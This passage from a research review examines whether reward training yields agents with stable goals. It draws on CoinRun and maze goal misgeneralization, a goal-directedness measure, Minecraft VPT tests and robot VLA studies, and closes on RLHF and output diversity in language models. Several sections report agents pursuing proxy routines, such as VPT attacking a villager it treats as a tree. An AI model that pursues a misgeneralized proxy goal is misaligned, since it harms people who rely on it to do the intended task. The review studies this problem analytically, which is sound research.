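Their remedy replaces average return with regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return. A second program searches for high-regret levels and adds them to training. If the policy ignores the cheese, this program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner, much as AlphaStar's exploiters kept attacking the main agents' weaknesses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of these levels it meets after training. The guarantee assumes that developers can train on the awkward levels and reward the right outcome in them. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced misgeneralization compared with ordinary training but did not eliminate it.

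The coin and maze agents learned from reward alone. Starting from a clone could help if the recordings show people turning back for coins in the middle of a level. An anchor to the clone might then preserve that habit even though the reward never required it. But if every demonstrator also found the coin on the right, cloning would teach the same confusion before reinforcement learning began.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

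MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formal measure based on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two ways of predicting a policy's actions. One assumes that every action is equally likely. The other assumes that the policy pursues a utility function $U$, a score for outcomes, with some level of competence $\lambda$. For a single decision, this second prediction is

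$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid s) \propto e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid s, a]},$$

so actions with better expected outcomes are more likely when $\lambda$ is positive. The measure is the improvement in prediction at the best-fitting $\lambda$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\lambda(a \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. With several decisions, the improvements add up.

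In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose that the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is $\lambda = \ln 2$, which predicts exactly this behaviour, because $2/(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.8$. The score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

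The same formula gives scores for other mice.

| Behaviour | Position of the cheese | MEG toward cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Left or right equally often | 0.19 |
| Always goes to the cheese | Left or right equally often | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | Left or right equally often | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | Always right | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | Left or right equally often | 0 |

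The mouse that avoids cheese scores as high on MEG as the one that always finds it, because the cheese's location predicts both behaviours equally well. The mouse that always goes right is a simpler version of the CoinRun agent. It gets the highest possible score while the cheese stays on the right and zero once the cheese moves. MEG can therefore distinguish a goal from a routine only when measured in situations where the two lead to different actions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

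The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any policy that acts without randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome, and a policy can score low because the researchers didn't measure the outcome it pursues. Easy goals also provide little evidence. In a small grid world, policies that were optimal for the given reward scored lower as the researchers enlarged the area that counted as success, because more ways of acting would have succeeded by chance.

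MEG also doesn't distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy affects a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, its score for the earlier outcomes is at least as high as its score for the later one. A high score for collecting keys could therefore come from an agent whose goal is to open chests or from one whose goal is to collect keys. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for a large game, and the experiments used only a grid of 40 squares.

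### What the diamond-seeking Minecraft policy does in strange situations

For VPT, the best evidence comes from direct tests. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the version trained to obtain diamond pickaxes by changing its situation and by examining its network. They studied only one trained network, and they ask readers to treat the results from the changed situations as anecdotal.

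When VPT succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes between 3 and 10 minutes. Its memory covers only six seconds, so it can't be following a plan that it made at the start and remembers. It could still have a stable goal, because it had the same objective in every training episode. Its weights could therefore contain a lasting tendency toward the pickaxe that doesn't require any memory of the current episode.

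The researchers investigated how VPT tracks its progress through the task. Parts of the network respond most to the last three or four frames and to a few important earlier moments, such as when a block breaks. VPT also uses the items visible on the screen, though it performs well when they are in unusual places, including parts of the inventory that appear only after it opens a menu. When the researchers erased its memory at every step, it ran to a tree, struggled to chop one log and never crafted anything. VPT therefore needs recent context to act, even when a single frame should be enough to show what comes next. This fits a chain of routines in which each step sets up the next, but a policy with a lasting goal would also need context to track its progress.

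In one test, the researchers gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore would earn about 20 times as much reward. VPT chose the tree in the first attempt and the ore in the second. Two attempts are weak evidence, since this result is compatible with VPT choosing the ore anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent of the time. Even with more attempts, the test would be hard to interpret, because a diamond pickaxe also requires sticks, and a policy whose goal was to make one might sensibly collect wood first.

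In another test, VPT began with enough logs to make a crafting table, which should have let it skip its usual first trip to a tree. In most of the episodes, it crafted with the logs and carried on with the task. On the first try, however, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees, which looks like a routine that has to start at the beginning. When the researchers tried to record this behaviour, they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again.

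The ordinary episodes are more informative than the dropped logs, which are an anecdote about a very rare mistake. They show that VPT can craft without chopping a tree first, but not that it was pursuing a pickaxe, because a routine such as "craft when there are logs in the inventory" would produce the same behaviour. A harder test would remove something halfway through, such as the crafting table after VPT has made a stone pickaxe, and check whether VPT gathers wood and makes another table.

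The best-known test placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves, with invisible blocks to keep it there. VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches, in roughly 30 per cent of episodes. The researchers had to construct this scene. In an ordinary village, VPT sometimes attacked villagers who happened to stand under leaves, but they ran away and it stopped attacking.

Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It seems better described as a perceptual error, because VPT treated the villager like a tree trunk. In one recording, it punched the villager for a few seconds, about as long as a log takes to break, then looked up to chop the real logs above. In another, it checked its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping. Its network also did not seem to distinguish the villager clearly from the tree. If VPT was trying to get wood,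 it was pursuing its usual goal with the wrong object.

The behaviour alone can't rule out the other description, because something brown under leaves had almost always been a tree in training, just as the coin had always been on the right. When the researchers let VPT attack only if it gave the attack a probability of at least 99 per cent, it left the villager alone but still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, then got stuck trying to dig through grass. This preliminary result favours partial confusion, since it suggests that the network gave a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking a real tree.

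In a final experiment, the researchers looked for a goal inside the network. They recorded its activity in front of a tree and in an empty field, then added three times the difference to its activity while VPT played. VPT kept punching the air with no tree nearby. When they subtracted the difference instead, it did not punch a tree right in front of it. The network therefore contains activity that is linked to trees and drives attacks. This activity represents a cue. To represent a goal, it would have to stand for an outcome, such as having wood, and guide different actions toward that outcome in different situations. Adding the activity also left VPT unable to do some things it could do before, so the intervention affected more than its response to trees.

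The evidence suggests that VPT has a flexible set of routines that usually leads to better tools. It doesn't show whether a lasting goal of obtaining a diamond pickaxe connects these routines, because no test blocked VPT's usual route and counted how often it found another.

### Robots whose target moves

Robot experiments have tested changes of this kind with many more attempts. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared a cloned policy with a reward-tuned one, both built on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The cloned policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations, and more data did not improve it further. The reward-tuned policy first learned from 140 demonstrations, then trained with PPO on a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

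Training varied the objects, the tables and the positions of the object and the plate. The arm always started in the same pose, and the object stayed in place unless the arm moved it. The tests used positions outside the training area, random starting poses, and an object that jumped to a new place at the fifth step.

| Test | Cloned policy | Reward-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
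| Object and plate outside the training area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

When the object moved, the cloned policy kept 37 per cent of its normal success rate and the reward-tuned policy kept 79 per cent, based on success rates averaged over three runs. In the examples the researchers examined, the cloned policy carried on despite position errors, while the reward-tuned policy recovered from failed grasps and followed the object to its new place. The cloned policy also sometimes kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it was already holding.

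By the behavioural definition, the reward-tuned robot comes much closer to having a stable goal. It usually got the object onto the plate even when its starting point or target changed. But it sees only the current camera image and has no memory of earlier ones, so a moved object is much like a new attempt in which the arm starts somewhere else. The robot can respond to a target it sees, but if something briefly hid the object, it could not remember where the object had been.

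The cloned policy's failures may also reflect missing skills more than a missing goal. After the object moved, the cloned policy grasped the right object in only 57.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.1 per cent for the reward-tuned policy. Liu and colleagues point out that the demonstrations probably never showed how to recover from such a change, whereas reinforcement learning took the arm through a wider range of positions and angles. Reward may have helped mainly by giving the robot this practice. Researchers could test this by cloning a policy from an equally wide range of situations, including corrections like those Ross, Gordon and Bagnell collected from their expert. If that policy did as well as the reward-tuned one, the variety of experience would explain the result better than the reward.

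Another of the study's tests resembles the coin experiment. During training, the target was always the same yellow plate, so a policy could have learned to look for that plate and ignore the container named in the instruction. The researchers replaced the plate with two unfamiliar containers and named one of them. The reward-tuned policy succeeded in 59.9 per cent of attempts. It had succeeded in 75 per cent with a single unfamiliar container, so choosing between two at random would have given about 37 per cent. The cloned policy also beat random choice, with 45.8 per cent against about 31, so neither policy had simply learned to look for a yellow plate.

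Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only pick-and-place tasks, and only in simulation. Their demonstrations also came from a motion planner and may lack the variety of human movements. The experiment therefore shows what reward can add to a policy cloned from one consistent source, but whether a policy cloned from many people would become equally persistent is still untested.

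## Whether the result is one agent or many instructed skills

A trained robot policy might put milk in a basket on one command and close a drawer on the next. Whether we should call it one agent depends on what stays the same when the command changes. The policy has unity of weights if a single network carries out every instruction. It has unity of conduct if the same habits appear under every instruction, such as always approaching objects from the left. It has unity of goal if it pursues one outcome whatever the instruction. A policy can have any one of these without the other two.

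| System | Weights | Conduct | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft network that digs, swims or chops wood on request | Shared | Varies | Varies |
| A robot that passes each command to a different network, all cloned from the same cautious operator | Separate | Shared | Varies |
| AlphaStar's networks for Terran, Protoss and Zerg | Separate | Varies | Shared |

The AlphaStar entry assumes that the three networks pursue winning, which is what training rewarded. Under that assumption, a single AlphaStar network has one set of weights and one goal, but its behavior varies with $z$.

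### Why one reward might produce one agent

The argument for a single agent is that reward tends to strengthen whichever successful way of acting is already most common. Because a network's skills share weights, a habit rewarded in one context can also spread to contexts where nobody rewarded it. After enough training, the policy might act in one characteristic way everywhere, and instructions would change only the details.

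A little evidence supports the first part of this argument. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) taught VPT to follow instructions, partly with recordings of existing versions of VPT playing Minecraft. They switched between two versions during each episode to vary the recordings, but avoided pairing two reward-tuned versions because these "all act quite similarly". One of these had started from the base policy and another from the house-building clone, so training on reward seems to have made them converge. But this is a passing remark rather than a measurement, and none of those versions took instructions, so it doesn't show that one way of acting would persist under different commands.

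### Competence as a collection of services

On the opposing view, broad competence can consist of many bounded services, each of which does a task on request. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own aims. Translation, one of its examples, may require extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but the task ends when the text has been translated.

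Drexler argues that skills and goals are easier to separate in machines than in people. A system can learn human-like skills by imitation and exploration without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. He also distinguishes the learning algorithm, which changes the weights without performing actions, from the trained agent, which acts and need not learn from doing so.

He warns against concluding much from a system's choices fitting some utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. But an agent that acts only once cannot be inconsistent, so it meets the conditions trivially. Several such agents do not form a single agent either. A person can ask one service to criticise another's proposal, which would make no sense if the two were one agent.

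Finally, Drexler expects strong optimisation for a task to remove abilities that the task doesn't need. A race car, for example, is built for speed and can't carry a busload of passengers. This depends on the unneeded abilities having a drawback, such as extra computation, that the optimisation takes into account.

Drexler accepts that services could be combined into a unitary agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it. His case is also weaker for a VLA than for a group of separate systems. He defines a service by what a system does, so one network can provide many services. But if a person asks that network to criticise its own proposal, the same weights produce both the proposal and the criticism, which may share mistakes.

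### Paying for whatever the instruction asks

Both views make predictions about a policy whose reward depends on the instruction. Let $\ell$ be the instruction and $p(\ell)$ how often it occurs. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\ell p(\ell)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \ell)}\big[\, G_{\text{shared}}(\tau) + G_{\text{asked}}(\tau, \ell) \,\big],$$

where $G_{\text{shared}}$ is any reward that the policy can earn under every instruction and $G_{\text{asked}}$ is the reward for doing what this one requests.

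Suppose there is no shared reward. A robot is told to "fetch the milk" half the time and "fetch the butter" the other half, and it earns a reward of 1 for bringing the right item. A policy that always brings milk averages 0.5, while one that follows the instruction averages 1. The single reward function rewards different outcomes depending on the instruction, so the argument for a single agent fails with respect to outcomes.

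It may still hold for habits. If the robot can grip either carton by the top or the side, both grips earn the same reward. If the robot happens to develop a preference for side grips while practising with the milk, the shared weights may carry that preference over to the butter, and the reward would not correct it. The policy would then achieve separate outcomes in the same way.

A reward shared across instructions, such as AlphaStar's reward for winning under every $z$, tends to make the policy more like one agent. A time penalty would similarly favour speed under every instruction.

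Even the robot with no shared reward could be described as having a single goal, which is to do whatever the instruction asks. Any set of instructed tasks fits this description, so it is informative only if it predicts something that a set of separate skills would not. The most useful test is to give the robot an unfamiliar instruction. A policy with this general goal should make a sensible attempt at the new request, while one that has only tied a routine to each command should fail or carry out a familiar task instead. This test isn't decisive, because general skills such as grasping would help with many new requests in either case.

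### Learning one task after another

If reward imposes one way of acting on every context, practising one task should damage performance on others. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simple Recipe Works* by training VLAs on several tasks in succession. Each task came with a written instruction and a reward of 1 for completing it. While learning a new task, the policy couldn't practise the earlier ones or use their data. Previous research had found that such training often causes severe forgetting.

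The main experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion weights, on three sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. In each set, the researchers trained on five tasks and kept five others for testing. They first cloned a policy from 10 demonstrations, or 432 for the longer tasks, so that it sometimes succeeded. They then trained it with GRPO, without a KL anchor, for 10,240 episodes per task, or 5,120 for the longer tasks.

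To measure forgetting, let $S_{i,j}$ be the success rate on task $j$ after training on the first $i$ of $T$ tasks. Forgetting is the average loss since each task was new:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{j=1}^{T-1} \big(S_{j,j} - S_{T,j}\big).$$

A task that falls from 90 per cent just after practice to 85 per cent at the end contributes 5 points. A negative value means that earlier tasks improved during later training.

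| Average over three runs | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on trained tasks, before | 56.9% | 55.6% | 83.0% |
| Success on trained tasks, after | 81.2% | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Forgetting, in points | 0.3 | 1.0 | −2.4 |
| Success on untrained tasks, before | 51.5% | 19.6% | 83.4% |
| Success on untrained tasks, after | 57.1% | 25.4% | 86.6% |
| Trained tasks, practised together instead | 85.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% |
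| Trained tasks, separate added weights for each | 79.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% |

The policy forgot almost nothing and got better at tasks it had never practised. Practising all five tasks together gave somewhat higher success rates on them, but Hu and colleagues could close the largest gaps by doubling the practice on the weakest task. Three methods that restrict changes to the weights made learning harder, with final success rates between 66 and 70 per cent on the spatial tasks.

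The version with separate added weights comes closest to a set of independent skills. Each task had its own small addition to the network, used only for that task, so practising one task could not interfere with another. The policy that shared one set of weights across tasks still did slightly better on the trained tasks, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, so sharing did no visible harm. It also let practice help with untrained tasks, which separate additions could not do.

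Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the researchers changed the camera position, the lighting, the robot's position or the order of the tasks, and when they tested two other VLAs in different simulators. These results count against the idea that reward forces one way of acting on every task. Training on some tasks also improved performance on others, which doesn't fit the race car comparison. Forgetting probably stayed low because dropping an ability saves nothing in a network of fixed size, so reward does not favour it.

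### What protected the skills

Hu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the spatial tasks, replacing one part of the method at a time. One part was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, training all of it means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 32 has only 262,144.

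| Version | Trained tasks, before and after | Forgetting, in points | Untrained tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 56.9% → 81.2% | 0.3 | 51.5% → 57.1% |
| Cloning demonstrations instead of learning from reward | 56.9% → 29.9% | 78.7 | 51.5% → 1.1% |
| Small network instead of a pretrained VLA | 66.8% → 13.1% | 11.4 | 56.2% → 0.0% |
| Training all the weights, without LoRA | 56.9% → 7.3% | 40.9 | 51.5% → 0.0% |

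These failures differ in kind. The cloned version lost 78.7 points on average, so it must have averaged at least 78.7 per cent success on the earlier tasks before later cloning overwrote those skills. The small network mostly failed to learn. Its final average of 13.1 per cent over five tasks means it averaged at most 16.4 per cent on the first four. Adding the 11.4 points of forgetting gives an average of at most 27.8 per cent just after practice, far below where it started. Its forgetting score is low because it had little success to lose.

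The researchers say reinforcement learning helps because it is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from its own attempts. Cloning raises the probability of a demonstrated action no matter how unlikely the policy was to take it, whereas learning from its own attempts changes the policy's behaviour more gradually.

Their explanation for the large network is that it has so many weights that a change useful for one task rarely disturbs the others. They tested this by measuring how much a new task's gradient falls on weights that matter for earlier skills:

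$$E = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}.$$

Here $g_d$ is the gradient for weight $d$, and $f_d$ is that weight's importance to the earlier skills, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network. The comparison is rough because the researchers scaled importance separately in each network. The small network also had a different design and far less pretraining, so its failure can't be attributed to size alone. Still, VPT's reward-tuned version had only 248 million weights, which may help explain why it forgot so much without an anchor.

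The low rank of the LoRA correction may matter less than the size of the change. At rank 512, LoRA changed the weights in about as many independent directions as full training, but forgetting was only 0.6 points. Full training changed the weights about ten times as much in total. It also used the same learning rate as LoRA, so full training with smaller steps might have caused less forgetting.

### Success without variety or separate goals

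The success rates measure how often the robot completes a task, regardless of how it does so. A robot that once grasped bowls in four ways and now uses only one could therefore show no forgetting. Hu and colleagues did not compare the robot's movements before and after training, so its behavior may have become more uniform while its success rates rose.

The tasks also provide little evidence about the policy's goals. All ten spatial tasks end with a black bowl on a plate, and their instructions differ only in where the bowl starts. A policy that pursued this one outcome could retain its success just as well as a policy with five separate goals. The object tasks all end with something in a basket. The longer tasks have more distinct outcomes, such as placing a book in a desk organiser or putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, but the policy may be able to identify each of these tasks from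 the objects on the table, without the instruction.

A better test would keep the scene the same and change only the instruction, sometimes halfway through an attempt. One of the other simulators came close to this. The policy practised turning on a kitchen tap, and the untrained tasks included turning it off. Average success on the untrained tasks rose from 18.8 to 21.5 per cent, but the average does not show whether the robot turned the tap off when asked.

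### A small policy attached to a frozen robot model

Engineers can also keep skills separate by limiting which weights they train with reward. *RL Token* never trains the VLA with reward. It first trains a copy of the VLA π0.6 to imitate 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of one task, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. It also trains an encoder to compress the VLA's internal activity into a short vector, the RL token. It then freezes the VLA and the encoder and trains two small networks from scratch: a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that adjusts the VLA's movements.

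If $\tilde a$ is the movement that the VLA proposes and $a$ the one the actor chooses, the actor's loss is

$$L = -Q(x, a) + \beta\, \lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2,$$

where $x$ combines the RL token with measurements of the robot's own position, and $Q$ is the critic's estimate. The second term works much like a KL anchor, except that it compares the actor's movement with one proposal at a time. If the VLA sometimes approaches from the left and sometimes from the right, the actor can refine either approach. Some of the VLA's variety could therefore survive, though the experiments did not measure it.

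The VLA handles the easy parts of the task, and the actor takes over for the 5 to 20 seconds that need the most precision. During training, a person decides when to switch. With the Ethernet cable, the VLA often approached the port, backed away and tried again, while the actor pushed the connector in in one fluid motion. When its first try failed, the actor pressed and wiggled the connector, which no demonstration had shown. Half of the actor's attempts were faster than every human demonstration.

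This system has separate weights and separate habits but works toward a single outcome. It resembles Drexler's services because its designers built it that way. Each task had its own actor and one fixed instruction, so the experiments can't show whether reward would keep several skills apart inside one network. Freezing the VLA protects only the skills it still has when frozen. The researchers had already trained it to imitate a single task, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment, cloning new tasks erased nearly all success on untrained ones. The *RL Token* experiments did not test whether the VLA could still perform other tasks.

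### Giving instructions to a specialised Minecraft policy

Lifshitz and colleagues taught VPT to follow instructions by further cloning, without reward. They trained the policy to predict the player's actions given a summary of what was happening in the recording at a moment up to ten seconds later. If the player was digging up dirt by then, the recording became an example of how to get dirt. The summaries came from MineCLIP, a model that relates Minecraft videos to text. A small network converted written instructions into similar summaries.

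The resulting agent, STEVE-1, collected 75 times as much dirt when asked for dirt as an uninstructed version of VPT did, and 22 times as many seeds when asked for seeds. But a common way of acting persisted beneath the instructions. Without further help, the policy often ignored the request and did what it would have done anyway. The researchers therefore calculated its preferences with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference:

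$$f = (1 + \lambda)\, f_{\text{instructed}} - \lambda\, f_{\text{uninstructed}}.$$

Each $f$ is a set of scores that determine the action probabilities. Suppose the policy has two options and digs with probability 0.3 when uninstructed and 0.6 when asked for dirt. With $\lambda = 5$, the probability of digging rises to 0.999. Tuning $\lambda$ made STEVE-1 collect 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did with $\lambda = 0$. This is evidence that its behavior is partly unified, although the shared habits may have come from cloning rather than reward.

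STEVE-1 also relied on people to break a project into steps. It almost never succeeded when asked to build a tower, but it succeeded half the time when asked to collect dirt first and then build. A policy that pursued the tower as a goal would have fetched the blocks by itself. However, training had never used goals more than ten seconds ahead, which may explain the failure. After more training, STEVE-1 sometimes gathered logs before building.

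Reward-tuning a network on the steps toward a pickaxe did not stop it from later learning to follow varied instructions. In an experiment for STEVE-1, Lifshitz and colleagues gave the same instruction training to four networks: one with random weights, the base policy, the early-game clone and a reward-tuned version. The reward-tuned version generally did best. STEVE-1's main agent could show that specialisation is reversible if it began from reward-tuned weights, but the paper gives the size of the network behind it without identifying which trained version it was.

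This does not show that the reward-tuned network had kept the base policy's other skills. Its advantage was clearest in chopping trees and crafting, which the pickaxe reward had reinforced. Even the network that started with random weights learned to collect dirt fairly well, so success at that task is little evidence that earlier skills survived. The instruction training also included recordings of people building houses and of the base policy playing, from which the network could have relearned lost skills. Researchers could test whether a skill is recovered or relearned by removing every recording of one unrewarded skill, such as picking flowers, from the instruction training and checking whether the reward-tuned network could still perform it when instructed.

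## How far the comparison with language models holds

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of human writing. Developers often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies of the kind people prefer. The two stages resemble the training of AlphaStar and VPT, so it is tempting to apply what we know about one kind of system to the other. Spelled out, the comparison makes four claims:

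1. A base language model and a cloned game policy both predict the conduct of many different people.
2. Training on reward reweights both mixtures in the same way.
3. Both therefore lose variety.
4. Both therefore acquire a stable character or goal.

### Predicting many people

The claim about prediction holds up best. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base language model as a simulator that can play endlessly many characters. The model gives some probability to every character who fits the text so far, rather than settling on one at the start, and each new sentence rules some of them out. A cloned policy uses its past actions in the same way to infer which demonstrator it is imitating.

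Their illustration is the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a language model only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without picking an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Likewise, if the clone of Ann and Ben had played a game as Ann and someone rewound it to before the first aircraft, the clone might play on as Ben.

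Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, though its characters can appear to have them. Their argument is conceptual and is about models that have not yet had any reinforcement learning. Their conclusion matches what we should expect of a policy like VPT, which was cloned from people with different aims. It fits AlphaStar less well, because AlphaStar's demonstrators all wanted to win.

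A language model also has to predict more than a game clone does. A game clone predicts one player's actions, and the game supplies everything else. A language model predicts the whole document, including what other speakers say and how events turn out. If a story seems to be heading for a villain's defeat, the model will tend to write the defeat, however cleverly the villain has planned. The network's output can therefore depart further from a character's goal in a story than from a player's goal in a StarCraft game.

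### The same formula with a learned reward

The reweighting formula for anchored training applies to language models unchanged, and in one respect it fits them better. When a model writes a reply, choosing a word always leads to the same next situation, the old text plus that word. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rely on this in their analysis in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. The formula therefore doesn't need the correction for luck that it needed for a Minecraft policy, which can't control where the ore is. Luck matters again once the model has to deal with a person's answers or the results of a web search.

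The reward itself is often very different. Minecraft can count iron ingots, but no program can count how good a piece of advice is. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the learned reward. This turns disagreement between people into a difference in reward. Suppose a base model gives two opposing answers to a moral question equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. The fitted rewards differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the anchored optimum multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, so the model gives that answer 98 per cent of the time.

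Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) likewise warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference for the majority view. A robot that earns the same reward for lifting a cup by the handle or by the rim doesn't have this problem, because an anchor preserves the proportions of equally rewarded behaviours. But RLHF seldom rewards different answers equally on questions that divide people.

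Some language models also learn from measured rewards, for example when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. The comparison with robots is much closer for these models, since many different solutions can earn the same reward.

### An early example that was not RLHF

A 2022 essay on OpenAI's text-davinci-002 seemed to provide strong evidence that RLHF destroys variety. The model was far more confident in its answers than the base model, and its output varied much less. The essay was originally called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but its author then learned that OpenAI had not trained this model with RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the version on the website of the research company Conjecture, drops "due to RLHF" from the title and asks readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text mentions RLHF.

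*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to copy samples that people rated highly, a slightly different method from RLHF that used the same human feedback data. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that this model's outputs narrowed more than those of models trained with RLHF, some of which were less predictable than their base models. A commenter on that post disagreed, having found text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, less varied than text-davinci-002, but based this on an impression from using the models.

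The correction means that reinforcement learning did not cause this particular collapse, but human judgement still selected what the model copied. Repeatedly copying selected successes can amount to reinforcement learning, as it did in the card game of Douglas and colleagues. The episode therefore doesn't settle whether selection by people's ratings, rather than the algorithm that applies it, causes most of the narrowing.

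### Where variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite a finding by Kirk and colleagues that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. They track output diversity through each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the data and the intermediate versions.

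The researchers compared three lines of models built from the same base model. The Think models were first trained to copy about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models. The Instruct models started from the Think models at that stage and then learned from a broader set of examples. Both lines next went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and then through reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 replies and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the average change on 15 sets of tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

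| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying examples | −62 | −38 | – |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it largely to the choice of data, since the same method had very different effects in the two lines. The Instruct models started from the Think copy, and training them on broader examples restored some of the variety lost in that copy. On PRISM, which tests whether a model offers only one perspective on contested topics, the Think line lost 78 per cent of its variety. The researchers attribute this to its two teacher models, which could not represent the range of human views. This stage has no real counterpart in AlphaStar or VPT, because both kept copying people until the reward stage, while the Think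 models switched from copying a vast number of writers to copying two models.

The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety only because they changed very little, which would make them weak evidence that reward preserves it. On a set of school mathematics problems, they got 49 to 61 per cent right on a single attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. The average also includes tasks such as story writing, for which most of them had no relevant reward. Reinforcement learning could narrow behaviour sharply when it bore directly on a task. On the same mathematics problems, it reduced variety in the Instruct line by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's variety.

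Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, as it did when the robots stopped missing objects in different ways. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only correct replies. They found that 83 per cent of the loss remained on prompts with strict formatting rules, but only 38 per cent on short programming problems. The rest came from removing errors.

### Why rare correct answers get rarer

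Gai and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity among correct answers to two biases. One is selection bias, which arises because training can reward only the answers it samples. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. In 16 attempts, the common solution has a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once, while the rare one has a 28 per cent chance. Training will therefore often reinforce the common solution and miss the rare one.

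Their second bias, reinforcement bias, is that a common solution gains more probability than a rare one even when training rewards both. If training triples both probabilities, a common solution might rise from 20% to 60% and a rare one from 2% to 6%. The common solution gains 40 percentage points and the rare one only 4, but the common one is still ten times as likely. By the anchored formula, this bias doesn't narrow the choice among correct solutions, but selection bias does, because it leaves some of them without any reward.

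The proposed remedy gives correct answers a bonus that is larger if the base model found them unlikely:

$$r_{\text{new}}(\tau) = r(\tau) - \gamma \ln P(\tau) \quad \text{if } \tau \text{ is correct}.$$

With $\gamma = \beta/2$, the optimum shrinks the tenfold difference to about threefold. The method rewards variety only when the answer is right, like DRIVE's bonus for unusual successes in robots. In experiments on mathematics and number puzzles with models of up to 8 billion weights, a version of this method raised success both on a single attempt and over several, by up to 6.7 per cent.

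A bonus for variety, given to right and wrong answers alike, was less reliable. It improved performance on Countdown, a puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt performance on a set of mathematics problems with few. For games and robots, too, the value of keeping several methods depends on how many of them work.

### A stable character is not yet a stable goal

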